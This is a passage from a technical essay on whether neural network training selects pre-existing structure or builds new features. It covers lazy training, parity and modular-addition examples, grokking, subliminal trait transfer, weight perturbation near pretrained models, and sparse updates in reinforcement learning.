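Suppose someone chooses N functions of the input without knowing S and then fits only their coefficients. Give them the 100 inputs as extra functions for free, which takes care of the sum and leaves the parity. There are

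M = 100!/(49!·51!) ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁸

possible sets S. The parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so we can picture them as M perpendicular arrows of length 1. The N + 100 chosen functions span at most N + 100 dimensions. If we project all M arrows onto that space, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most N + 100. The mean squared error, averaged over the choice of S, is therefore at least

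1 − (N + 100)/M

Getting it below 0.5 takes about 5 × 10²⁸ functions. If S always contains about half the inputs, the number of functions needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Now train a hidden layer on the same target. Give each neuron a fixed positive constant bⱼ, called a bias:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Every hidden weight starts at zero, and every output weight aⱼ starts at +1 or −1. Since bⱼ is positive, every neuron is on for every input vector, and the network outputs a constant. The gradient for wⱼ, averaged over all input vectors, is −aⱼ times the average of y·x. That average is 1/7 for each coordinate in S and 0 for every other coordinate, and the parity contributes nothing to it. A single step of size 7 therefore gives neuron j a weight of aⱼ on every coordinate in S and 0 on the rest. If z is the sum of the coordinates in S, the neuron now computes ReLU(bⱼ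 + z) or ReLU(bⱼ − z).

The parity depends only on z, which can take 50 values, the odd numbers from −49 to 49. Fifty neurons are enough to fit any function of z. In one such set, 48 neurons use the biases 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 47, once with each sign of aⱼ, and the other two use biases of 49 and 50 with a positive sign. The first 48 each bend at a different value of z between the two ends, and the last two supply a constant and a slope. Fitting the output weights is then an ordinary least-squares problem, and gradient descent converges to a perfect solution. If the network draws its signs and biases at random from these 50 combinations, 500 neurons will include all 50 about 99.8% of the time.

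So a few hundred neurons succeed where 10²⁸ fixed functions fail. The proof simplifies training by starting from exactly zero, averaging over all possible inputs and training the layers one after the other. It also relies on the sum in the target, which reveals S in the first step. If the target were the parity alone, the first gradient would be zero and the hidden weights wouldn't move. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) mentions a family of results on such "staircase" targets, where learning a simple component helps the network learn a more complex one.

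The lower bound applies to a lazy network because, with N weights, the network fits coefficients for N fixed functions, one for each weight, and adds the result to its starting output. The bound still applies at infinite width, because a frozen kernel trained on n examples produces a combination of n fixed functions, one for each example. The kernel would need about 5 × 10²⁸ examples to meet the bound.

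The gap also appears on less contrived tasks. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) examines networks trained to classify two symbols as the same or different. When features moved, pairs of hidden weights lined up in the same or opposite directions, which let the network compare the symbols directly. Lazy networks couldn't form this pattern and relied on statistical associations, which took far more training data.

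### Lottery tickets in the tangent space

John Wentworth's 2021 essay *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* uses the linear approximation to defend a version of the idea that training selects. Wentworth doubts that a random network contains a neuron that reliably detects dogs, and argues that pruning doesn't reveal one either. He tentatively proposes that the tickets are the functions in the tangent space at initialization. On this view, training rules out every ticket that doesn't fit the data and, in effect, picks one of the rest at random.

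This version requires much less of the random network. There only has to be some combination of small weight changes, spread over the whole network, that would turn the output into a dog detector, even if no neuron detects dogs to begin with. With millions of weights, there are a great many such combinations.

For a lazy network, the proposal is nearly right. Training does search the tangent space, but it doesn't pick at random among the tickets that fit. Once the starting weights θ₀ are drawn, the formula for the frozen kernel contains no further random choice, and gradient descent goes to the fitting solution nearest to θ₀.

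The evidence on ordinary networks mostly contradicts what Wentworth takes as an empirical finding, that large networks' weights change so little in training that the linear approximation works well. The ResNet-18 that George and colleagues trained in the ordinary way moved well away from its starting kernel. In the parity example, the tangent space at the start contains only constants and weighted sums of the inputs, so it doesn't contain the solution.

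In a reply to the essay, one commenter reports that networks confined to the tangent space usually do worse than the originals, "but not by a lot", and notes that the tests mostly used easy problems. This fits the finding by Geiger and colleagues that fully connected networks often did better in the lazy regime. On easy problems, the tangent space at initialization contains good solutions. Their existence doesn't show that ordinary training uses them, and the same was true of strong lottery tickets.

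A modified proposal would fit the evidence better. If the kernel settles after a few epochs, the solution may lie in the network's tangent space at that point. Frankle and colleagues made the same change to ordinary lottery tickets when they introduced rewinding. But by then the data have already shaped the set of tickets. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the tangent space at the end of training to bound the gap between training and test error. The usual NTK analysis uses the tangent space at the start.

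### Can a lazy network learn features?

The division between lazy training and feature learning is open to dispute. St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that a lazy network's features do evolve when measured across a whole layer rather than in single neurons. If each of 10,000 neurons changes by 0.01, the layer as a whole changes by 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This total doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider, and it is what changes the output. They also prove that, even in the limit of infinite width, training changes the inner product between a layer's responses to two different inputs, a standard measure of how similarly the layer treats them.

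Their proof writes the inner product as a sum over neurons, without dividing by the width. The sum grows in proportion to the width, while the change from lazy training stays about the same size, so the change becomes a vanishing fraction of the sum. If you divide by the width, as analyses of very wide networks usually do, the features look frozen, though both sides agree about what each neuron does.

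The accompanying experiment is harder to interpret. St-Arnaud and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved.

| Change in the last hidden layer | 10,000 neurons | 30,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer (length of the change) | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Most-changed neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |

In lazy training, each neuron should change less as the network gets wider. Here the neurons changed more with width, so this network may not have been in the lazy regime.

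### Reweighting and the meaning of "new"

Bordelon and colleagues raise the opposite difficulty with a model whose features change although nothing new appears. Their network has N features, each a mixture of functions taken from the kernel of an infinitely wide network. Training changes the mixtures, but a constraint keeps them within the span of the N starting features. The paper defines feature learning as a change in the kernel, and the kernel does change, but only because some existing features gain weight relative to others.

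This reweighting is useful when the task is hard for the initial kernel. The paper measures difficulty with a number β, where tasks with β below 1 are hard, and argues that real datasets tend to be of this kind. After t training steps, with an unlimited number of features, the loss on a hard task falls as

t^(−β) in lazy training, and t^(−2β/(1+β)) with feature learning

At β = 0.5, reducing the loss tenfold takes 100 times as many steps in lazy training but about 32 times as many with feature learning. On easy tasks, the loss falls at the same rate in both regimes. The model's predictions often matched the behaviour of real networks, including convolutional networks trained on images.

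However, reweighting in this model only speeds up learning. With unlimited training, the loss reaches a floor that falls at the same rate in both regimes as the number of features N grows. In the parity example, by contrast, training the hidden layer removes an error that would remain under any reweighting of the starting features.

A feature can be new compared with the network's starting neurons but mostly old compared with its starting tangent space. In the three-neuron network, training the hidden weights turned neuron A into one that responds to x₂ alone. But the starting tangent space already contained a function equal to x₂ on every input where A originally fired, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1). The linear approximation and the trained network differ only on inputs where training changed whether A fires. On (−1, 1), for example, the trained network outputs 1 and the approximation outputs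 0.

The choice of comparison doesn't account for the parity example. Before training, no neuron responded more to any input in S than to the other inputs, and no function in the tangent space approximated the parity better than a constant. Some setting of the weights could always express the parity, but this is true of everything a network learns, so it isn't evidence that the parity was already present.

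## Does a head start at initialization decide which features win?

Even if a random network lacks a feature, some parts of it may be closer to forming that feature than others. In Bebchuk and Shavit's Boolean networks, for example, complete patterns formed more often where a nearly complete one already existed. Whether such a small advantage decides the outcome depends on how features grow.

Suppose two features start with strengths of 0.012 and 0.010. If each grows in proportion to its strength, so that dx/dt = x, the first stays exactly 20% ahead. Suppose instead that growth is proportional to the square of the strength:

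dx/dt = x², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

At t = 83, the strengths are about 3.0 and 0.06, so a 20% lead has grown to a roughly fiftyfold one. In a network, growth stops once no error is left to correct. If that happens when the stronger feature reaches 1, the weaker one stays at about 0.057.

### Eleven frequencies in every neuron

The best-studied case of such growth is modular addition, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 23, 15 + 12 gives 4. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Neuron m has 23 input weights θₘ[j], one for each number, and 23 output weights ξₘ[j], one for each possible answer.

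Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves. For each neuron, therefore,

θₘ[j] = αₘ⁰ + Σₖ αₘᵏ cos(ωₖj + φₘᵏ)

ξₘ[j] = βₘ⁰ + Σₖ βₘᵏ cos(ωₖj + ψₘᵏ)

where k runs from 1 to 11 and ωₖ = 2πk/23. The magnitudes α and β say how strongly each frequency is present, and the phases φ and ψ say where its wave peaks. At initialization, every neuron contains all 11 frequencies. After training, each neuron has essentially one, and its output phase is twice its input phase.

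The gap D = 2φ − ψ is the misalignment. To see why it matters, take a neuron with one frequency and let it square its input instead of applying ReLU. The useful part of its output for answer j is then proportional to

cos(ω(x + y − j) + D)

At D = 0, this peaks at the correct answer. At frequency 1, each 15.7 degrees of misalignment moves the peak by one number, so with D at 47 degrees the peak for 5 + 9 would be at 17 instead of 14.

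He and colleagues analysed this squaring version, starting from very small weights. Early in training, each frequency in each neuron approximately obeys

dα/dt = 2p·αβ·cos D

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

dD/dt = −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D

These equations don't link one frequency to another, so at this stage the frequencies grow independently. Magnitudes grow when D is below 90 degrees and shrink when it is above. Growth speeds up as the phases align, and larger magnitudes speed up the alignment.

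If α = √2·β, a ratio that the equations preserve, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ²·cos D. For an aligned frequency, this is the x² law with time rescaled. Misalignment causes a delay, which we can calculate because β³·sin D stays constant at the same ratio. A frequency that starts 45 degrees out of line takes only about 5% longer to take off than an aligned one of the same magnitude. A frequency with a 20% lead in magnitude over a perfectly aligned one would have to start about 87 degrees out of line to lose its advantage.

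He et al. proved that when all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate its neuron. They didn't prove this for unequal magnitudes, but in their experiments the winning frequency typically had a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment. In ReLU networks, the main frequency also produces small components at its multiples.

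### What training selects and what it builds

Training selects one of 11 frequencies already present in the neuron. These frequencies aren't subnetworks. Each of the neuron's 46 weights contributes to every frequency, so no mask over the weights could keep one frequency and delete the rest.

Training also builds a good deal. It turns the input and output phases until they match, and it leaves each neuron with a nearly pure wave. The network as a whole also acquires a method of adding that no single neuron has. Even an aligned neuron favours some wrong answers, because its output contains two further waves that depend on its phase. When many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly, these unwanted waves cancel. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. With all frequencies equally represented, the squaring network's output for answer j, when x and y differ, is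 proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[j = x + y] + (p/4)·([j = 2x] + [j = 2y])

where each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds after taking remainders, and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 9, the answer 14 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 10 and 18 score 4.75 each, and everything else scores −1.

The frequency that wins in a neuron does not produce a low loss by itself. He et al. constructed networks of 128 neurons and measured their loss. The loss was about 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11 frequencies, 1.64 with only one frequency, and 4.82 with all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle. Assigning equal probability to each of the 23 answers would give a loss of 3.14.

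Random initialization already spreads the neurons' phases evenly, so the neurons don't need to coordinate to produce that spread. But it also scatters their misalignments, so before training their peaks fall on different answers and nearly cancel. The initial network therefore doesn't contain a weak version of the joint method that training could amplify.

### Testing whether the head start matters

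A correlation between starting and final strength could have some other cause. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, went further by changing the starting strengths. Their networks had a trainable embedding for each number, with up to 128 dimensions, followed by two hidden layers. Each frequency corresponds to a circle on which the embeddings are arranged. With p = 59 there are 29 possible circles, and typically three to five remained after training.

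A circle's starting strength affects which circle survives training. For each of ten fixed embeddings, Ding and colleagues redrew the other starting weights and the training data 50 times. The correlation between a circle's initial strength and its chance of survival was 0.85. A circle survived nearly every time when they strengthened it before training, and rarely when they weakened it.

A head start doesn't completely decide which features win. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues gave two circles substantial strength and left all the others near zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but sometimes a circle that started near zero survived instead of the weaker one. They also trained a classifier to predict survival from a circle's strength and growth at the fourth training step, and it was right 83.8% of the time. That accuracy means little unless similar numbers of circles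 survived and failed, because if five of 29 circles survive, always predicting failure is right 83% of the time.

A circle's value also depends on which others survive. A trained network stripped down to one circle couldn't do the task, whereas three circles brought the loss close to zero. The early equations of He and colleagues don't include this dependence.

These experiments avoid a weakness of the evidence from winning tickets. A ticket's mask contains information from the trained network, but here researchers can list the possible circles and measure their strengths before training starts. They did, however, learn to look for circles by studying trained networks, and few other tasks have such a list.

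He and colleagues also cite a theory by Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) that divides neurons into dormant ones, which change to maximize a utility function, and active ones, which change to minimize a cost function. If a dormant neuron's utility depends on what the active neurons have already fitted, then its starting weights can't alone determine which frequency it ends up with.

### Grokking

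To study grokking, the late jump in accuracy on new data, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. They divide the run into three stages.

1. By about step 2,200, the network gets every training pair right and about 70% of the test pairs. The test score comes from symmetry. The network treats 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 identically, and about three-quarters of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. It fails on all the others.
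2. Until about step 10,000, the leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the rest. Test loss drops sharply.
3. Once the training loss is close to zero, weight decay is almost the only force left. It slowly removes what remains of the unwanted frequencies, and test accuracy creeps up to 100%.

By the end of the first stage, neurons already show a leading frequency, mixed with others that help fit the training pairs. The late jump therefore need not mean that the network first stores the answers and later discovers a rule. Much of the later change is removal, which resembles pruning. Weight decay then selects among components that the first stage has already strengthened and partly aligned.

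Several groups, including Kumar and colleagues (2024), describe grokking as a transition from lazy training to feature learning. In this account, a network first fits the training examples by reweighting features that are still close to their random initial values, and it generalizes once the features themselves have changed. The stages that He and colleagues found fit this account only loosely, because the network's features were changing substantially while it memorized. In both accounts, a network can fit its training data before its features are good enough for new data.

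### Width and luck in sparse parity

In modular addition, every neuron starts with every candidate feature. Parity is harder because training can't start from zero weights without the sum that was added to the target in the earlier example. Random starting weights do give a small signal, even for parity alone. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Barak and colleagues (2022) found this signal is enough for SGD to train a single neuron on parity.

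Edelman and colleagues asked what happens when data are limited. The target is the product of k unknown inputs out of n, each +1 or −1. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps and τ the error in each gradient, which takes roughly 1/τ² examples to achieve. They proved that if

r·T / (τ²·δ) ≤ ½·C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n, then for some parity the first T steps reveal nothing about the target, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof allows the gradient errors to be as unhelpful as possible.

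If 4 of 100 inputs are relevant, there are 3.9 million possible sets. With 1,000 weights, 10 steps and 1/τ² = 100, the chance of learning anything about the hardest parity is at most 51%. With a tenth of the data, it is at most 5%. More weights, steps or data can each raise this limit, and so can repeating the whole run with new random weights.

Width helps by providing more chances for a neuron to start well. Suppose each hidden neuron starts out connected to only s random inputs, with s smaller than k. A few neurons will happen to be connected only to relevant inputs, and these need less data to find the remaining ones. Edelman and colleagues proved that gradient descent can identify all k inputs, up to constant factors, with

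(n/k)ˢ neurons and (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples

For n = 100 and k = 10, raising s from 2 to 4 multiplies the width by 100 and divides the number of examples by 100. In experiments with 50 runs per setting, wider networks likewise succeeded with less data.

Edelman and colleagues call the lucky neurons "winning lottery tickets". Gradient descent can build the feature in these neurons from fewer examples, though they don't compute the parity before training. A lazy network has no such advantage and needs on the order of nᵏ examples, however wide it is.

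### Circuits with two halves

According to one argument about transformers, luck plays a larger role. If a text mentions "Mira Patel" and later "Mira" again, a language model can predict "Patel" with an induction circuit made of two attention heads. The first head records at each position which token came before it. The second finds a position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token there. The first head's record is useful only if the second head uses it, and the second head needs that record to find a match, so neither head seems able to start forming unless the other already exists. On this argument, the random network must have contained a rough version of at least one head by luck.

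A small model shows how much luck this takes. Let a and b be the strengths of the two halves, let their product be the output and let the target be 1. With half the squared error as the loss,

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

If a and b both start at exactly zero, neither changes. If a starts at 0.01 and b at zero, b begins to grow, which then makes a grow. If both start at 0.01, they reach half strength at about t = 4.1. Starting both at 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, only delays this to about t = 8.7. Nearly any random start would work, so two-part circuits don't need an unusually lucky one.

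Longer chains are more sensitive to starting strength. If the output is a product of three equal strengths, each strength x initially grows at a rate of x². A circuit that starts at 0.01 therefore takes about 100 time units to grow large, and one that starts at 0.0001 takes about 10,000. Small leads are decisive for the squaring neuron in modular addition because its useful output is proportional to α²β, which is also a product of three strengths. Two equally useful two-part circuits would instead keep their ratio, so a 20% lead would stay at 20%.

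A second reply is that one half may form because it is useful for something else. Knowing the previous token helps with many predictions, such as completing a word that the tokenizer has split. Training could build the first head for that purpose, and the second head could then learn to use its output.

Zhong and Andreas found a usable two-step attention pattern in untrained layers after training the embeddings. Rough versions of both steps therefore seem to be common in wide random transformers, so a network can have this kind of head start without a lucky initialization.

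The model is much simpler than a real head, which has thousands of weights. While the signal for the circuit is weak, gradients from other tasks may move those weights in other directions. A stronger start could then matter more than the model predicts. One could test this the way Ding and colleagues tested circles, by strengthening one random head's attention to the previous token before training and checking whether the circuit forms there more often.

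### Traits that pass between models

Subliminal learning may look like further evidence for lottery tickets. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, can pass it to another model through data that never mention it, such as lists of numbers. In their tests, the trait transferred when both started from the same base model but not when they started from different ones. One proposed explanation is that models with the same starting weights share a winning ticket, so training one on the other's outputs changes the same sparse set of weights.

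A simpler explanation doesn't involve lottery tickets. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a small teacher network on digits only. Besides its ten digit outputs, the network had extra outputs that were given no target. A student network then learned to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without ever seeing a digit or a label. It classified 75.2% of digits correctly when it shared the teacher's starting weights, but only 9.5%, about the same as guessing, when it had different ones.

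The mechanism follows from the linear approximation. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let H hold the rates at which the extra outputs change with each weight. The student's outputs are then off by about Hd. A gradient step with step size η moves its weights by η·HᵀHd, and the overlap of this move with d is

d·(η·HᵀHd) = η·|Hd|² ≥ 0

So each small step moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. If both began at the same weights, d consists entirely of what the teacher learned, but if they began at different weights, d is mostly the difference between two random draws and is too large for the approximation. The argument doesn't require any sparse set of weights. It does assume that the models stay close together, and Li and colleagues found that over a long training run the individual steps helped only weakly, though consistently.

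In language-model experiments, the teacher and student usually start from the same pretrained model, so transfer between them is weak evidence about random weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns a single direction that produces the trait when added to the model's internal activity. Removing that direction from the teacher while it generated the data prevented nearly all of the transfer. The direction presumably came to produce the trait during pretraining.

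Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the effect of the random initialization from that of pretraining. They trained small Pythia and OLMo student models on numbers generated by teacher models that had a favourite animal. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control model did, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points. "Pretraining data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the choice of texts for OLMo.

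| Teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initialization only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Starting from the same random weights helped a trait transfer between models in Pythia, but gave no advantage in OLMo when the models didn't share data. Some transfer occurred even when the models shared neither starting weights nor data. In Pythia, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's produced 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer, so part of the signal isn't specific to any model. Transfer through numbers was weak between early Pythia checkpoints and rose sharply later in pretraining. This delay has no obvious explanation if a ticket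 in the random weights carried the trait.

Researchers still disagree about when transfer occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it disappears when training updates all the weights, rather than only the small matrices added by a method called LoRA. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding noise to the weights strengthened the effect, which suggests that accidental structure in the weights carries some of the signal. Such structure could differ between models without being a subnetwork that was good at anything.

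## Does fine-tuning select among things that pretraining built?

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which has features and circuits that its random starting network lacked. The idea that training keeps and amplifies existing parts fits random networks poorly, but it is much more plausible for fine-tuning because the parts already exist. As with lazy fine-tuning, though, evidence of selection at this stage doesn't show how pretraining produced those parts.

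### Guessing near pretrained weights

Guess and check can't train a language model from scratch, but Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that it often works close to pretrained weights. They added a small random number to every weight and measured how often the model's score on a task improved. Their solution density is

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where θ is the list of pretrained weights, s is the score, and ε is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The scale σ was 0.005. If the score is accuracy, δ(0.05) is the chance that a random nudge raises it by at least five percentage points.

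The density δ determines how many guesses one needs. With N guesses, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. If the density is one in a thousand, 3,000 guesses have a 95% chance of at least one success. If it is one in a billion, the same number of guesses has about a three-in-a-million chance.

Gan and Isola perturbed Qwen2.5 language models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, 1,000 times each. Solution density rose steadily with model size. The small models were near a local peak of accuracy, where most changes did harm, while the large ones had better settings all around them. Perturbations that helped on one task tended to hurt on others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

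They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, random nudges barely changed its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the nudged networks continued a test line in many different ways, some of them close to correct. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already predicted the test line almost perfectly, so nudging it couldn't help.

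An ordinary slope in a task's accuracy can produce a high density of helpful nudges, even if no finished experts surround the model. Suppose a random nudge lowers accuracy by one point on average through general disruption, and the slope adds a normally distributed change with a standard deviation of two points. About one nudge in 740 then raises accuracy by five points or more. If the slope is twice as steep, about one in 15 does. Pretraining can leave a slope on any particular task because it lowers the average loss over all kinds of text.

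Gan and Isola turned these nudges into a training method called RandOpt. They sampled up to 5,000 nudges, scored each perturbed model on a small set of examples, kept the best 50 models, and combined their answers to each new question by vote. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on models of up to 8 billion weights. It did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and accuracy stayed near zero at every size when they started from untrained networks.

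Much of RandOpt's advantage comes from voting, since the reinforcement-learning models in the main comparison answered only once. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a target number, a quick run with 2,000 guesses reached 70%. Models trained by reinforcement learning for 500 steps reached about 79% when they also had 50 votes. Some of the gains were also superficial. On school maths problems, one model gained 19.0 points from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from correcting wrong ones.

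### The same gains with frozen weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce them. Perturbing a single layer produced much of the improvement. They then left the weights unchanged and perturbed only the logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token.

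Each of their variants adds its own fixed list of random numbers to the logits, one per token in the vocabulary. One variant might slightly favour "therefore" and disfavour "so" on every question. The procedure is otherwise the same as in RandOpt. They also tested plain voting, in which the original model answers each question many times with some randomness and the most common answer wins. The table shows accuracy in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model.

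| Task | Original model | Perturbed weights, 5,000 guesses | Perturbed logits, 1,000 guesses | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| Stories (ROCStories) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
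| Chemical reactions (USPTO) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Voting helps because correct attempts tend to give the same answer. If a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, the right answer wins nearly every vote among 50 attempts. So on a strong model, most of RandOpt's gain doesn't require changing the model.

Choosing the best variants matters more on weaker models. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model reached at most 34.3% on Countdown with plain voting and 37.4% with perturbed weights. On the chemistry task, most of the same model's gain came from naming the most common reaction type more often, and it still scored lower than it would have by always naming that type.

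The challenge undermines RandOpt's success as evidence that weight space contains many experts. It doesn't overturn the density measurements, which score perturbed models one at a time without voting. Dufour and colleagues also accept that useful structure may exist near pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights.

### Why some behaviours are easy to reach

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked how much of what fine-tuning adds depends on the input. They trained a "shift adapter", a single list of numbers per layer that is added to the model's internal activity. These numbers are the same for every input and all the model's weights stay frozen, so any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from computations the model could already do.

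Average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks was 62.0% before adaptation, 74.6% with a shift adapter, and 74.5% with LoRA. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million.

They also measured how precise a shift has to be. For the typical behaviour, at least 90% of the gain remained when they scaled the shift to anywhere between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained size, or rotated it by up to 34 degrees.

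Random guessing worked more often for behaviours with wider regions. Gröger and colleagues perturbed the weights 300 times, kept the 20 best perturbations and tested them on fresh examples. For the quarter of behaviours with the narrowest regions, this search never found a perturbation that still helped, whereas it found one 17% of the time for the quarter with the widest. This is only a correlation, but it explains Gan and Isola's result without assuming that a perturbation creates any new skill.

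Testing on fresh examples matters because the best of several hundred random perturbations will look good partly by luck. On school maths, the search found a perturbation that also helped on fresh examples in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only about a fifth of the 20 best perturbations did.

The strongest evidence for selection comes from repeating the same fine-tuning at different points in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tried to make OLMo-2-7B answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 of them, but a shift adapter succeeded with only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. So at the early checkpoint, fine-tuning probably had to build something that pretraining later supplied.

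However, a shift can succeed even if the model didn't already have the knowledge. Gröger and colleagues also trained shift adapters on an arbitrary word table, which pretraining couldn't have taught. These adapters did as well as LoRA, which means the shift had stored the table. The researchers therefore count a capacity as already present only if the shift also works on inputs that weren't in its training data.

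### Reinforcement learning and sparse updates

Another argument for selection is that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a model's weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. The pattern held for seven training algorithms and ten models. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% or more of the weights.

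They then returned to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and trained only the weights that had changed the first time. This produced nearly the same model as full training, with 94.0% of weights matching under one algorithm and 90.5% under another. It was also slightly more accurate than the fully trained model. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

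This resembles a winning ticket, and Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as going beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis. But the weights outside the set keep their pretrained values and still take part in every computation, whereas in a winning ticket the other weights are set to zero. The experiment locates a set of changes but doesn't show that this set performs the task by itself. As with winning tickets, the mask comes from the end of training.

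Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Language models usually store weights in BF16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that rounding erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

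Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where the small changes add up. Reinforcement learning also tends to use smaller steps than supervised fine-tuning, which may explain part of the contrast between them.

Two further tests support this explanation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the step size, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights more precisely had the same effect. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the set of changed weights keeps growing as reinforcement learning goes on, though Mukherjee and colleagues saw the growth level off in one run.

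Rounding alone doesn't explain why separate runs change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's matrices, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. But the overlap vanished when they rotated the model's weights in a way that didn't change its function.

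That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every run finds the same subnetwork for reasoning. The rotated model computes the same function, so the overlap must depend on how the pretrained weights represent that function. Part of the overlap likely arises because small weights have lower rounding thresholds and the same weights are small in every run. Zhu and colleagues found that training only small weights, away from the matrices' dominant directions, closely followed the course of full training.

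The sparse updates do show that reinforcement learning often makes modest changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also produced sparse updates when the model learned from its own correct answers, and that preference training produced dense updates when the examples came from other sources. A model that already sometimes produces good answers needs only a small change to produce them more often.

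### New ability or better odds

Researchers usually use pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning changes behaviour beyond raising those odds. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for random guesses.

Suppose a base model (pretrained but not fine-tuned) solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one correct attempt is enough, the base model almost always solves A and solves B 92% of the time, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50%. Training has made the model much more reliable on A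 but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but lowered it with 256.

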